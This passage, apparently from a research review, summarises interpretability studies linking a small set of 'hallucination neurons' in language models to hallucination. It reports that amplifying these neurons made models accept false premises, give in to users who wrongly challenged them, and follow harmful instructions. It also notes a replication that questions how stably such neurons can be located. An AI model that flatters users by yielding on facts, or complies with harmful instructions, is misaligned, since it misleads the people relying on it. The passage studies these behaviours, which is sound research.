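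Other evidence suggests that reducing hallucination could make models less compliant. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict fairly well when it would hallucinate. Across six models, making these neurons more active generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), give in to users who wrongly challenged them, and follow harmful instructions. Damping the neurons generally had the opposite effect. On this account, a model hallucinates partly because it complies too readily with users, and a less compliant model might refuse to write the Moon essay more often.

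A later study casts doubt on how precisely researchers can locate this tendency. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to two small models and again found neurons that predicted hallucination. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model behaved much like others the method had not selected, so a slightly different analysis could have chosen a different set. Switching off the selected neurons also lowered that model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. The study did not test whether the neurons were linked to compliance with harmful or false requests.

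Gao and colleagues changed individual neurons, while Mahmoud and colleagues shifted the whole model along a learned direction. This difference may explain why the two studies suggest opposite conclusions. Reducing hallucination could therefore make a model more or less likely to argue for a falsehood, depending on the method.
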